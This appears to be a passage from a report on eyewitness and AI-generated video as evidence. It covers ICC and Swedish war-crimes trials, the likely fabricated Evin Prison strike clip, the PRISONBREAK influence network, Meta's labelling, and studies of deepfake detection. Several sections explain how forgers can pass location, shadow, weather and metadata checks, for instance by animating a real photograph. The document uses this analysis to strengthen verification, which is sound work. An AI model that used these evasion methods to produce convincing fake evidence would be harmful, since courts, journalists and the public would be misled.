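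Sakhanh replied that posts could appear late because the group depended on satellite equipment and on administrators abroad. A delay could explain a late timestamp, but it would not change the date written in the post. His stronger evidence was a film of a comrade's funeral, in which he gives the date as 4 May. The district court thought that 4 May was probably the date the comrade died, late in the evening. This is plausible, because the first post suggests that the operation had begun before midnight.

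The date of the killing came from a different film, in which the fighters pose with their prisoners and captured weapons. This film was on YouTube by 11:04 on 7 May. The judges concluded from the shadows in both films that the events took place around sunset, which was at 19:23. The posing film must therefore have been filmed no later than 6 May. Sakhanh had also said that the shooting came soon after the posing, on the same day.

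Long shadows could equally mean early morning, and the judges did not explain how they ruled this out. They did compare the two films, which could settle the matter, because longer shadows in the execution film, the later of the two, would mean the sun was going down. Sakhanh himself recalled that the shooting took place in the afternoon.

The time from 3 a.m. on 5 May to sunset on 6 May is 40 hours and 23 minutes, and the district court put the maximum at 41 hours. Counting from midnight, when the attack began, would give about 43 hours.

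The investigators obtained the upload times from Google, along with an FBI memorandum about the time zone Google used. But a footnote in the judgment puts Syria two hours ahead of UTC, when it was on summer time and three hours ahead. The sunset time of 19:23 is correct only for summer time. The error makes no difference here, because 11:04 UTC was well before sunset in Syria with either offset, but an error of an hour could matter in a case with a tighter timeline.

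Forty-one hours is very little time to assemble judges and witnesses, hear a defence and allow an appeal. Other evidence contradicted Sakhanh. A former Syrian judge testified that rural Idlib had no courts at the time. In the speech before the shooting, the speaker promised revenge and mentioned neither charges nor a sentence. Sakhanh had also told police that the men were condemned for shooting at the rebels, a different accusation from rape and murder.

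The appeal court upheld the life sentence and said it would have reached the same conclusion about the killings even if the gap had been a few days longer. But the short gap made it much harder to believe that Sakhanh had been misled about a trial, because he knew how little time had passed.

Al-Werfalli might have tried the same defence, given the decree he read out before the largest of the killings. The ICC judges noted that they had no information showing that his victims had received a proper trial, but they had heard only from the prosecutor.

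In October 2025 a Swedish appeal court upheld a life sentence over the filmed killing of a Jordanian pilot, whom Islamic State burned to death in a cage (Svea Court of Appeal, *Conviction also in the Court of Appeal*, 2025).

### How the ICC admits and weighs recordings

The ICC has no special rule for video. Article 69(4) of its founding treaty allows judges to rule on the relevance or admissibility of any evidence, taking into account its probative value and any prejudice it may cause to a fair trial or to the fair evaluation of a witness's testimony. The article doesn't require such a ruling, and judges often don't make one during a trial.

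*New evidence, new challenges* (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, 2026) describes the court's approach as laissez-faire. The parties submit their evidence, and the judges consider the admissibility criteria only at the end of the trial. A video can therefore be on the record for years before anyone learns whether the judges believe it.

For documents and recordings whose makers do not testify, the judges look at the content, the source or author, that person's role in the events, and the chain of custody. The Asser Institute's *Assessment of digital evidence* takes these factors from an earlier ICC case about interference with witnesses. The judges weigh the factors, so a gap in one need not rule out the evidence.

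The Leiden Guidelines give more detailed advice, based on international courts' past decisions on digital evidence. A party that offers an excerpt from a video should state whether the full footage was available and who cut it. The other side may then add further excerpts for context. In the case of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia leader, the defence offered parts of a video that showed community leaders at an event. The judges let the prosecution add longer extracts to explain why those leaders were there. The guidelines also treat a video and its transcripts and translations as parts of the same evidence, which matters when the judges don't speak the language used in the video.

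These rules deal with a common way of misleading a court without forging anything. Under the Leiden approach, a lawyer who offered the shorter version of the Rafah video would have to say that more footage existed.

### Disputed recordings in two judgments

At the trial of Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz, the defence denied that a video was genuine, which did not happen at trial in either Al-Werfalli's case or Sakhanh's. Al Hassan worked for the Islamist armed groups that controlled Timbuktu, in Mali, in 2012 and early 2013. The judges convicted him of some of the charges by majority in June 2024, according to the ICC's *Questions and answers* (2024). He received ten years in prison, and an ICC (2025) filing records that the appeals ended in March 2025.

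The ICC (2024) judgment is 822 pages long, and its ruling on the disputed videos is in a footnote. As McDermott and colleagues summarise it, the defence challenged the authenticity and integrity of several videos that nobody had formally authenticated. The judges still found them reliable, for four reasons:

- A witness recognised the places where some of the videos were filmed.
- A geolocation expert arrived at the same likely places.
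- Another expert used metadata to show when the files had been modified.
- Similar scenes appeared in other videos that had been authenticated.

The agreement between the witness and the expert is the best of these reasons, provided neither knew the other's answer. The modification dates and the similar scenes are weaker evidence, since a forger could produce both. Together the four reasons are persuasive for phone footage from 2012, when nobody could have generated it with AI, but they would be less persuasive for a video made in 2026.

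In an ICC (2021) transcript of a trial hearing, an image expert explained that analysts examine the questioned picture before a known one so that their expectations don't bias what they see. A lawyer asked whether seeing someone else's geolocation first would cause the same problem, and the expert agreed that it would.

The 2025 judgment against Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Édouard Ngaïssona is more informative about social media. According to Opinio Juris' *Lessons from and for Syria* (2025), the judges were not persuaded by the defence's suggestion that the Facebook material was "fake news", but they were cautious about what genuine Facebook records could prove. They held that the internet address linked to an account does not establish where its user was, and that the prosecution could not attribute a message to an account's owner without further proof that the owner had sent it. Similarly,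 phone records alone could not show who was using a handset.

This kind of caution could have affected the case against Al-Werfalli. The judges who issued his first warrant noted data indicating that the last video "may have been uploaded in the Benghazi area". If the data was an internet address, trial judges following the Yekatom approach would have wanted more evidence.

### What ICC judges told researchers

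Because rulings come late and are often brief, it is hard to know what ICC judges think of eyewitness video. To find out, McDermott and colleagues interviewed 11 sitting judges and one recently retired judge between October 2022 and March 2025, as part of TRUE, a Swansea University project on trust in user-generated evidence. They recruited the judges by email and promised them anonymity. Most interviews took place in The Hague, and four were on Zoom. The team used grounded theory, drawing themes from the transcripts rather than starting with hypotheses to test. Two researchers coded every transcript separately and then compared results.

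The court has 18 judges, so 12 is a good number to interview, although the membership changed during the study and the judges who agreed to talk may have been the more interested ones. Judges may also treat a particular video differently from how they say they would in an interview.

The judges were broadly positive. Five valued having a visual account made as events happened, and four said video could replace some live witnesses, who are expensive to bring to court and sometimes need to be relocated. But one thought relying on a single clip as direct evidence was "dangerous", and another warned that a conviction could be vulnerable on appeal if such a clip turned out to be false. A judge also recalled footage of a flogging in Timbuktu's market that proved the flogging but not who had carried it out.

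Nearly all of them wanted to know the source. One called it "the first port of call", and others asked whether the person filming had taken sides. A judge suggested that when the source is unknown, the court should consider the metadata and whether the person filming was at the scene. Four worried about the volume of footage. One noted that a poor country at war may produce very little, and that judges should adjust their expectations to the conflict. By that reasoning, a court should expect less video from Sudan than from Ukraine.

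The judges put most of the burden of authentication on the parties, expecting lawyers to check their own videos before submitting them and to challenge the other side's. They differed about what should happen when nobody objects. One said the party relying on a video must prove it is real, with testimony in court. Another thought it inefficient to demand technical proof of every uncontested clip, but wanted judges to be free to ask for proof whenever they have doubts.

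Nine of the 12 had heard of deepfakes before the study. They did not expect lawyers to get real footage excluded merely by calling it a deepfake, because a challenge would need a reasonable basis. Only one of the 12 wanted new admissibility rules.

Their confidence deserves some caution. Two judges first learned of deepfakes from the study's own consent documents. When one of them described the dangers, the interviewers reassured the judge that it would be rather difficult to convincingly fake the kind of video seen in such trials. That may have influenced the judge's answers, and the claim was easier to defend before March 2025 than it is now.

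Past cases partly support the judges. McDermott and colleagues cite Hausknecht's research on national prosecutions of international crimes, in which lawyers disputed a video's relevance, or what it proved about the accused, more often than its authenticity. Sakhanh's defence fits that pattern. Opinio Juris reports that challenges to authenticity have become more common, but the two findings can both be true if such challenges started from a low level.

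### Whether the defence can test a video

Flexible admission is well justified because a strict rule would exclude much genuine footage. Victims would lose most in places where phones are cheap and investigators can't visit. Some of the judges interviewed pointed out that easy admission also helps defendants, who may find video or messages that support their innocence.

The system works only if the opposing side can challenge the evidence. Opinio Juris' *Old Doubts, New Doubts* (2024) describes a 2022 mock hearing in which the prosecution offered a video of an airstrike in Yemen, found on Twitter. Its expert explained how investigators had established the place and date. The defence objected that the source was unknown and that the video was not the original. Any lawyer can make these objections without hiring an expert, but the defence would need one to show that the prosecution's expert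 had matched the video to the wrong ridge or misread a shadow.

International tribunals often lack the necessary software and expertise, which *Digital evidence and fair trial rights at the International Criminal Court* warns may lead to unequal treatment of the parties. Defence teams are usually worse off than prosecutors. Human rights groups and the makers of evidence apps also collect evidence mainly to support prosecutions.

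One judge gave McDermott and colleagues an example. Suppose witnesses send thousands of videos to the organisation behind eyeWitness, the app used in Congo, and it passes a selection to the prosecutor. The defence may want to see the rest, in case something in it helps the accused. The prosecutor doesn't have those files, so someone has to request them from the organisation. Even if the defence gets them, it may not have the staff to watch them.

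Late rulings make the imbalance worse. In the Yekatom and Ngaïssona case, the judges recognised 19,590 items of documentary evidence as formally submitted, according to a lecture by Hohler (2026). Checking each for ten minutes would take 3,265 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person. A defence team already knows its own items, but it can't tell which of the others will matter to the judges, so it has to divide its time among all of them or guess which to check.

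The judges' reliance on objections is therefore the weakest part of the ICC's approach. When a defence team doesn't object to a video, the judges can't tell whether it accepts the video or can't afford to have it examined. If judges ask for technical proof only when someone objects, a fabricated video is most likely to be accepted in cases against the poorest defendants.

Judges could reduce this risk without a stricter threshold for admission. Just Security suggests that they specify what information should accompany a recording, such as its metadata, where and how it was found, and its chain of custody. This would move some of the work to the party that already has the information. Judges could also say during the trial which videos they consider seriously in doubt, so that the defence knows where to spend its money.

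Defendants would have to meet any stricter threshold too. In May 2024 Yekatom's lawyers asked to submit 21 photographs, 25 videos and 33 metadata files from a former witness, along with other recordings. According to an ICC decision on the request, the prosecution asked the judges to reject 17 of the items.

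## Evin Prison, 2025: a suspected AI video of a real air strike

The ICC judges who convicted Al Hassan relied on several disputed videos partly because a witness and a geolocation expert agreed on the places they showed. A six-second clip from Tehran in June 2025 is probably fake, but it would have passed the same test. It shows the correct gate of a prison that Israel did bomb that day.

There is no doubt that Israeli forces attacked Evin Prison, where Iran holds many of its political prisoners, on 23 June 2025, near the end of a twelve-day war. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2025) places the attack between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m., based on satellite images, heat data, online videos and informed sources. Human Rights Watch identified eight apparent impact sites and verified two videos of the wrecked main entrance. Iranian officials said that at least 80 people died, including prisoners,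 visiting relatives and staff. Israel's military confirmed the attack within hours, and Amnesty International documented it in a separate investigation.

The clip is black and white and looks like security camera footage of the main entrance, with the label "CAMERA 07" in the top left corner. The gate explodes just before the two-second mark. An account on X posted the clip at 12:05, while bombs were reportedly still falling. About an hour later, Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, posted it with the words "Viva la libertad, carajo!" ("Long live freedom, damn it!"). *Fact check* (2025), by the German broadcaster DW, reports that The New York Times, the BBC and the German channel ARD used the clip and later deleted it. The Times told readers that the clip "appears to have been digitally manipulated".

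These outlets were right that Israel had bombed the prison, but the clip misled their audiences about what the attack was like. In *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, Alimardani and Gregory (2025), of the human rights video organisation WITNESS, point out that the clip shows a clean, precise strike on a gate, whereas the real bombs killed people across the compound and outside it.

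### The winter shrubs

The best evidence against the clip is an older photograph of the entrance, which DW found in a Persian-language Voice of America article from May 2023. The photograph was probably copied from an X post that January. It shows a wider view of the same scene. In both the photograph and the clip, the same tiles are missing to the left of the entrance and the shrubs in the lower right corner are bare. But photographs of the damage from June 2025 show trees and bushes in full leaf.

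Any two pictures of one gate will look alike, so the details of the match matter. If a camera moves one metre sideways, a shrub five metres away shifts by about 11 degrees and a gate 20 metres away by only about 3, so the shrub appears to move across the gate. A fixed security camera and a photographer on the street would be very unlikely to line everything up in the same way. The one innocent explanation is that the 2023 picture was itself a still from the security camera, but that camera would have recorded leaves in June.

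Alimardani and Gregory trace the still image to an article from 2021. If they mean the same photograph, it is older than DW thought. The exact date matters little as long as the photograph predates the strike.

The other clues are weaker. NZCity's *Video of explosion at Iran's Evin Prison suspected of AI manipulation* (2025), a republished article by the Australian broadcaster ABC, notes that the straight lines of a door wobble after the blast and that the camera label is in English. CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* adds that the sign above the door is wrong. But heavy compression can distort lines and lettering, and many security cameras outside English-speaking countries have English labels.

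All of this fits an image-to-video generator, a model that takes a still picture and usually a written instruction. The model starts with random noise in place of the frames and removes it in steps, adjusting the frames towards something that suits the picture, the instruction and the videos it was trained on. A real photograph would supply the building, so the model would only have to generate the movement. This would explain why the match is closest in the first frame and the oddities appear after the explosion.

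### How sure the analysts were

Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC that the video was too poor to analyze properly, either with forensic methods or with the detection models of his company, GetReal. He had "doubts" about its authenticity and thought it "more likely" that someone had used an image-to-video generator. DW called the clip "most probably" AI-generated. Alimardani and Gregory called it "likely" fake and said that the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, WITNESS's network of experts, supported this finding.

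Later descriptions of the clip were more certain. BBC Persian called it fabricated, and in October 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, called it AI-generated without qualification. But Citizen Lab describes its detection methods in general terms and gives no separate analysis of this clip, so its certainty adds little to what Farid and DW had found.

The photograph makes it very probable that someone fabricated the clip. Their use of AI is less certain, because an effects artist could have animated a still picture without it. The Times's wording, which did not mention AI, was therefore the safest. A court would rarely need to settle how the clip was made, since it would not be a recording of the strike in either case.

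### The accounts that posted it

GetReal traced the earliest copy it could find to a Telegram channel called "Iran Human Rights Society". Citizen Lab identified the X account that posted the clip at 12:05 as part of a network of more than 50 fake profiles, which it named PRISONBREAK (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, *We Say You Want a Revolution*, 2025).

The researchers had high confidence that one team ran the network. Almost all the accounts were created in 2023, but 99.5 percent of their posts came after the start of January 2025. About half had registered with email addresses from the same obscure domain. At least three quarters of the posts came from X's desktop site, although most people use X on a phone. The posting times matched normal working hours in the Middle East. The network's purpose was to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. From 12:36 on the day of the strike,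 its accounts told people in Tehran to go to Evin and free the prisoners. Nearly all of these posts attracted almost no genuine engagement.

Fittarelli and colleagues were less certain about who was behind the network. They set out three explanations and marked each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each. They considered an Israeli agency or its contractor most likely, and gave the United States a "medium-high" likelihood and any other government a low one. They stressed that they could not attribute the network conclusively. Israel and the United States can't both be highly probable as the sole operator, so these grades are better read as a ranking than as probabilities.

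Much of the case for Israeli involvement depends on timing. The network posted its clip a minute before the first genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers could find on X, and they concluded that someone had prepared the clip in advance. But the attack had begun at 11:17, about 48 minutes before the clip appeared, which is enough time to find a photograph of a famous gate and animate it. The researchers accept that a professional group could have worked that fast without advance notice, but think it less likely.

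Posts from before the attack would be much better evidence of advance knowledge. The Star's *A war beyond the bombs* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that posts in Persian foreshadowed the strike hours beforehand and urged Iranians to free the inmates. Fittarelli and colleagues date the first PRISONBREAK post they identified about an explosion to 11:52, after the bombing had started, so they and the article may be describing different posts.

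They also count Sa'ar's use of the clip as evidence against American responsibility. This is weak evidence, because a minister can share a viral video without knowing who made it. His post did affect how newsrooms treated the clip, since a senior official of the attacking country seemed to be vouching for it. CBS News reported that neither Israeli nor Iranian officials had commented on whether it was authentic.

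### Borhan Street

Eight days before the attack on Evin, Iranian state media circulated a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. It showed a bombed six-storey building, damaged cars and burst water pipes. Nobody disputes that the strike took place or that it killed civilians. Open-source investigators matched the buildings, and one investigator worked out the coordinates of two impacts.

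Experts disagreed about whether the video was authentic. Some of the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force's tools found signs of AI, and its specialists pointed to patches of blur and the odd way the blast moved motorcycles and pedestrians. BBC Verify and Farid found no conclusive signs of fakery. The video was a recording of a screen playing security footage. Recording it this way removed the original metadata and would explain some of the blur. The original file from the camera system might settle the dispute, but nobody outside Iran seems to have it.

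If the video is genuine, the doubts about it have discredited a record of civilian deaths. Full Fact faced a similar problem with a compilation of security-camera-style clips from the same war. Farid and a second expert thought one clip, in which a uniformed man runs across a room before an explosion, was probably real, though it appeared with others that were probably AI-generated. The camera in that clip goes dark after the blast, while those in the suspected fakes keep filming.

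### Landmarks, shadows and weather

A fake video can pass landmark matching only if it shows the right buildings and terrain in the right positions. In the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, three WITNESS staff members, Edwards, Wojciak and anlen, found that AI models generally could not recreate a real place well enough to survive rigorous checking. They were writing in late 2025, after the release of the video models Veo 3 and Sora 2. Investigators could still find wrong architecture, inconsistent shadows and impossible physics, but the three expected this limit to disappear.

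The Evin clip shows that a forger can already avoid the problem by starting with a photograph. The entrance also appears on Google Street View, so pictures of it are easy to find. An investigator can still look for details the photograph could not supply, such as changes to the site since it was taken, the scene beyond its edges, and the damage from the real event. A forger who works before or during an attack doesn't know what damage it will leave, such as which half of a gate will still be standing.

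Edwards and colleagues showed why it helps to know about recent changes to a place, using a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, that burned down in July 2025. They restored the building in a photograph with an image-editing model and added a security camera timestamp of 15 October 2025. Google's Gemini treated the date as correct and cited the shadows and street activity as support. Someone from Kut would have noticed the problem at once, but Gemini mentioned the fire only when asked whether the building still looked like that.

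Local knowledge can fail too. In an SBS podcast from Australia, a journalist describes how a fake video supposedly shot in his home town nearly convinced him. Investigators also need to check the reference pictures they use for comparison. Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* reports that BBC Verify found fabricated satellite images among the material circulating in 2026, so the satellite operator's archive is a safer source for an image than a social media post.

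A forger has to make the shadows match the sun's position at the claimed time. A clip made from a photograph keeps the photograph's shadows, which are consistent with each other but match the sun's position when the photograph was taken. In Tehran on 23 June, the sun was between 74 and 78 degrees above the horizon from 11:17 until the clip appeared, so a two-metre post would have cast a shadow of 45 to 60 centimetres. In mid January, the same post casts a shadow of at least three metres, even at midday. If the source photograph shows winter sunshine, the difference is visible without measuring.

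But a forger can do this calculation too. A careful one would pick a photograph from the right season and hour, or one taken on a cloudy day. Shadows that fit are therefore much weaker evidence that a clip is real than they used to be, though shadows that don't fit are still good evidence against it.

The same is true of weather. Edwards and colleagues used a Runway model to add snow and fog to a picture of the Sahara, so a forger who knows the weather can prompt a model to match it. The investigator can compare details in the clip, such as the direction of the smoke, with station records and other footage from the same hour. This works best against fakes that appear quickly. The forger at Evin either prepared the clip in advance, without knowing the weather, or had less than an hour to get everything right. The clip showed winter shrubs in a midsummer scene.

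### Metadata and reverse image search

Free programs can edit the date and coordinates in a video's metadata without any AI. The visible label on security footage is no harder to fake. Some AI generators add their own markers, and Alimardani and Gregory found fake videos of strikes on Tel Aviv that still had Google Veo watermarks. Such a watermark is strong evidence that a clip is AI-generated, but its absence means little, because a forger can crop it out or use a different tool.

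The investigator can instead look for data that the forger doesn't control. X sets the time of a post, and the ID number it assigned to the first PRISONBREAK copy of the clip converts to 08:35:43 UTC, or 12:05:43 in Tehran, so the clip existed by then. For security footage, the investigator should ask for an export from the recording system that includes the minutes before and after the blast. A camera numbered 07 suggests that there were others. At Evin, the request would have gone to a prison service under bombardment, in a country that does not admit independent human rights investigators.

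Reverse image search can find old footage with a new caption, and sometimes the photograph behind a fake, but only if the search engine recognises the picture. DW thought the Evin clip's poor quality and conversion to black and white made its source harder to find. PRISONBREAK also reused other accounts' videos, said to show people chanting from their homes at night. It cropped some and changed the colours of at least one, which Fittarelli and colleagues matched to an earlier post by its roof, foliage, antenna and light.

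A clip generated from text alone has no original for a reverse image search to find. An empty result used to be mildly reassuring because most fakes were recycled footage, but a new fake would now probably return nothing too. Investigators can still search for the first frame separately, in several crops, and compare it with old photographs of the place.

A search can also lead to the person who made a fake. In March 2026, AAP used a reverse search to trace an image of a mass funeral for children killed in a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The search led to an X user who admitted that the image was AI-generated and said he had shared it as a symbol of the tragedy. Iranian authorities said the strike had killed at least 165 pupils and staff, and the fake image was no reason to doubt that.

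### Sound, other cameras and the person filming

The bang from a real explosion one kilometre away reaches the camera about 2.9 seconds after the flash. By mid 2025, video models could produce realistic synchronised sound. UNB reports that in 2026 BBC Verify found a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, with audible explosions, in more than 300 posts. Some users asked X's chatbot Grok whether the video was real, and in several cases it wrongly said yes.

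A fake soundtrack can sound realistic and still have the wrong delay between flash and bang. Films usually play the two together, and a model that learned from films may do the same. But a forger can correct the delay with an ordinary editing program, or avoid the problem by imitating a silent security camera. A forger can't easily match a recording that somebody else made. At Rafah, for example, irregular gunfire tied Refaat Radwan's video to a colleague's phone call. Comparing soundtracks can also expose a fake. Fittarelli and colleagues found a PRISONBREAK video whose picture looped while its sound did not, and the sound was a shortened copy of audio from another video.

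Footage of one event from several angles is even harder to fake, because every crack, cloud of smoke and piece of debris has to appear in the right place at the same moment from each viewpoint. The models of late 2025 struggled to keep one real place consistent, so most forgers probably could not have produced a convincing set of views then. There is less evidence about 2026 models, because fact-checkers have mostly written about individual fakes that spread widely, and few have tested how well a model can show one event from several positions.

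Footage used to corroborate a clip has to come from an independent source. Within four minutes of the Evin clip, one PRISONBREAK account claimed to have heard the explosions, and another X account, which the researchers linked to the network with medium confidence, posted an AI-generated video of the prison burning. A hurried journalist could have counted the clip and these two posts as three independent sources. The other footage also has to show something specific that appears in the clip. Genuine videos of smoke over Evin proved that there had been a strike, but they couldn't show whether a security camera had filmed the gate exploding.

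The best remaining check is to contact the person who filmed the video. To pass it, a forger needs someone who can describe the scene, provide the original file, show what else is on the phone, and answer unexpected questions. An AI model can help invent a story, but it can't make someone have been at the scene. On the day of the strike, a man in Tehran whom WITNESS staff already knew sent them a video of smoke over the prison through WhatsApp. They could ask him where he was standing, but nobody could ask the account that posted the gate clip.

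Genuine witnesses are also more likely to fail the contact check than any other. Iran cut off most internet access for several days during the war, and anyone who sent footage abroad had reason to hide their identity.

### What a location match is now worth

A likelihood ratio expresses how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is the chance of finding the evidence if a clip is genuine, divided by the chance of finding it if the clip is fake. Multiplying the earlier odds that the clip is genuine by this ratio gives the new odds. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works.

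Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that a clip is genuine. Suppose also that 95 percent of genuine clips can be matched to their claimed location, with the rest showing too little to match, and that 1 percent of fakes can be matched. A match is then 95 times as likely for a genuine clip as for a fake, so it raises the odds to 95 to 1. If forgers build their fakes from photographs of the place, and 80 percent of those fakes match, a match raises the odds only to about 1.2 to 1 (0.95 / 0.80).

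Forgers don't all have to change their methods for this to matter:

| Share of fakes built from photographs | Share of all fakes that match | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a matching clip is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 95 | 99% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 10.7 | 91% |
| 50% | 40.5% | 2.3 | 70% |
| All | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |

When only a tenth of fakes come from forgers who use photographs, a location match has already lost almost nine tenths of its force as evidence.

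Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. An investigator can multiply the ratios for landmarks, shadows and vegetation only if a fake that passes one check is no more likely to pass the next. When all three features come from a single well-chosen photograph, a fake that passes one check will tend to pass the others, so the three together may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

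A check that doesn't depend on the picture can restore much of the evidential value that the location match has lost. Suppose investigators can find a convincing source for 60 percent of genuine clips but only 2 percent of fakes. Finding a source then multiplies the odds that the clip is genuine by 30, from 1.2:1 to about 36:1. Failing to find one lowers the chance that it is genuine from 54 percent to about 33 percent.

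That drop would be unfair to witnesses in a country like Iran, where few people who film can safely come forward. A missing source there, like a missing signature on an activist's clip, should barely change the odds. Edwards and colleagues don't calculate odds, but they make the related argument that a location match can show that an event plausibly happened at a place, not that the footage of it is genuine. They recommend that investigators document every step, rely on people who know the area, and treat AI tools as an aid to their own judgement.

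### The Oversight Board and the Haifa video

Most people who see a fake war video will never read an investigator's analysis of it, so how platforms label it matters a great deal. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, ruled on one such video on 10 March 2026. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations.

The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* describes a video posted on 15 June 2025 by a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source. The video showed ruined buildings, with the caption "Live now" and the name of the Israeli city of Haifa. The poster was in the Philippines. The video received more than 700,000 views. AFP had identified a nearly identical TikTok video as AI-generated, and unrealistic white birds flew through the scene. Six users reported the post, but nobody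 at Meta reviewed it. Meta's software also queued it for outside fact-checkers, who did not review it either.

Meta defended leaving the video up without a label. In *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), the company explained that it removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. The board agreed that the video did not have to come down, but held that Meta should have given it a "High Risk AI" label because it could seriously mislead the public during a war. By then the video was gone, because the board's questions had prompted Meta to investigate the page and disable three accounts behind it.

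Meta could automatically label only still images as AI-generated, using metadata that many generators add. For video, it relied on uploaders to disclose their use of AI or on its policy staff to step in. A page posing as a news outlet is unlikely to disclose it. The board made seven recommendations, including better detection, more frequent use of the high-risk labels, visible Content Credentials, and separate rules for AI-generated content.

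Mansour, the board's co-chair, describes Meta's reply of 8 May in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*. Meta declined to write separate rules. It said that it already followed one recommendation, had partly implemented three others and was assessing whether the remaining two were feasible. The board was still dissatisfied in September, as the headline of Bell's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (2026) shows.

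On 2 December Meta announced that it would limit the reach of unlabeled realistic AI-generated content and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly post it. In *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, Dupré (2026) doubts that Meta will enforce this effectively. Meta already required people to disclose realistic AI video, so the main change for video is the penalty.

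The penalty also makes a false alarm more harmful. If Meta's software mistakes a genuine video for an AI-generated one, fewer people will see it, and investigators who need it may miss it. Users can ask for a review, but someone who filmed an air strike just before the internet went down may not be able to ask in time.

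## Experiments on whether people and software can recognise generated video

Meta's new penalty will hurt witnesses only if a person or program mistakes their footage for a fake. Researchers can measure how often this happens by mixing real clips with generated ones and having people or programs sort them. Accuracy on video is mostly poor, and it depends heavily on which fakes the researchers used and how the files had been processed.

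### Judges, lawyers and other viewers

In *The Authentication Illusion*, Wang, Cerrone and Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. According to the abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance overall. They scored below chance on video and text, where they too often dismissed genuine items as fabricated, and at chance on images and audio, where they tended to accept fakes.

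Legal training made no difference. Participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. The task lowered their confidence, but the size of the drop was only weakly related to how well each person had done.

People can score below chance if they rely on a misleading cue. Someone who takes blur and shaky motion as signs of AI will reject a lot of real phone footage and accept a lot of smooth fakes. Their score then depends on which clips the researchers chose. If the 28 items were split evenly, seven were videos. Replacing one genuine clip that 80 percent of people call fake with one that only 20 percent call fake would raise the average for video by almost nine percentage points. With so few clips, a different selection could easily have put people above chance, however many participants there were.

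People did better in another large study, correctly identifying about two thirds of real and deepfake videos (University of Florida, 2026). They apparently did so by noticing odd movements, facial expressions and timing, which are little help with footage such as an explosion filmed from a balcony.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used footage closer to eyewitness video. The researchers had nine AI models generate new videos from the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises. Reviewers recognised 68.6 percent of the fakes from open-source models, but only 52.9 percent of those from closed commercial models and 40.7 percent of those from one commercial model, Seedance 2.0. All five reviewers accepted 633 of the generated videos as real.

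These accuracy figures don't carry over directly to a trial. Jurors usually have other evidence besides the video, such as a witness, a phone or a map, and they hear from an opposing party who has reason to point out flaws. Participants in an experiment also know that some of the clips are fake. That probably makes them more suspicious than ordinary jurors, though perhaps no more suspicious than jurors who have just heard a lawyer suggest that a video is a deepfake.

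The finding about legal training is more relevant, because a judge who decides by eye whether a video is real does much the same task as the participants. Wang and colleagues propose a stricter test for evidence when the opposing party has specific reasons to suspect it.

### Feedback, warnings and false claims

Telling people how badly they detect deepfakes doesn't seem to help much. TRUE, the Swansea University project behind McDermott and colleagues' interviews with ICC judges, tested whether feedback would reduce overconfidence. Jenkins and colleagues report that it improved neither accuracy nor the match between confidence and accuracy, though one kind of feedback lowered confidence slightly. Participants who received feedback also suspected later videos of being deepfakes more than a control group did. Jenkins and colleagues give no sample or effect sizes, so the result deserves only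 modest weight. If it holds, such feedback would make jurors reject more real footage without making them better at spotting fakes.

Falsely claiming that a real video is fake can also persuade viewers. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed people video evidence of a potential political scandal, followed by either an apology from the politician or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Participants rated the politician's leadership higher after the false claim, which the researchers attributed to more of them mistaking the video for a deepfake. This is experimental evidence for the liar's dividend, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect because an apology confirms that the video is real. Comparing the false claim with silence would have been fairer. *The Deepfake Effect* (Kumar, Burtscher and Eckhardt, 2025) reports preliminary results from a survey of 400 US voters, who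 also frequently mistook authentic political clips for deepfakes.

Warnings about actual fakes, by contrast, can have too little effect. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* describes three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. Some of them first read a warning that the video was fake. According to *Seeing is Believing*, a preprint of the same study, most participants relied on the video's content even when warned. A disputed confession may therefore still influence jurors after a judge tells them to disregard it. It would be safer to decide whether the video is genuine before they see it.

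### What the mock jurors discussed

The TRUE project runs jury simulations and experiments with lay people and legal professionals, and has a database of cases, according to UKRI's *Can deepfakes undermine justice?* Its 2023 mock trial over an airstrike in Yemen used a video that Bellingcat had verified. The video appeared to show a second strike landing as rescuers tried to free someone from the rubble, according to Swansea University's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial to test jurors trust*.

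The researchers recorded the trial, showed it to mock jurors and analysed the language of their deliberations. Jenkins and colleagues report that the jurors mainly discussed whether the evidence proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and attribute the jurors' acceptance of the video to trust in the expert witness. The researchers would need to show other jurors the same trial without the expert to measure how much the expert mattered. A test with a fake video would also be useful, since jurors who trust a careful expert may also trust a careless one.

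### How detectors work

A detector is software that estimates whether a file was generated or altered. Most detectors produce a score, and the user or developer sets a threshold above which the software flags a clip as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine clips.

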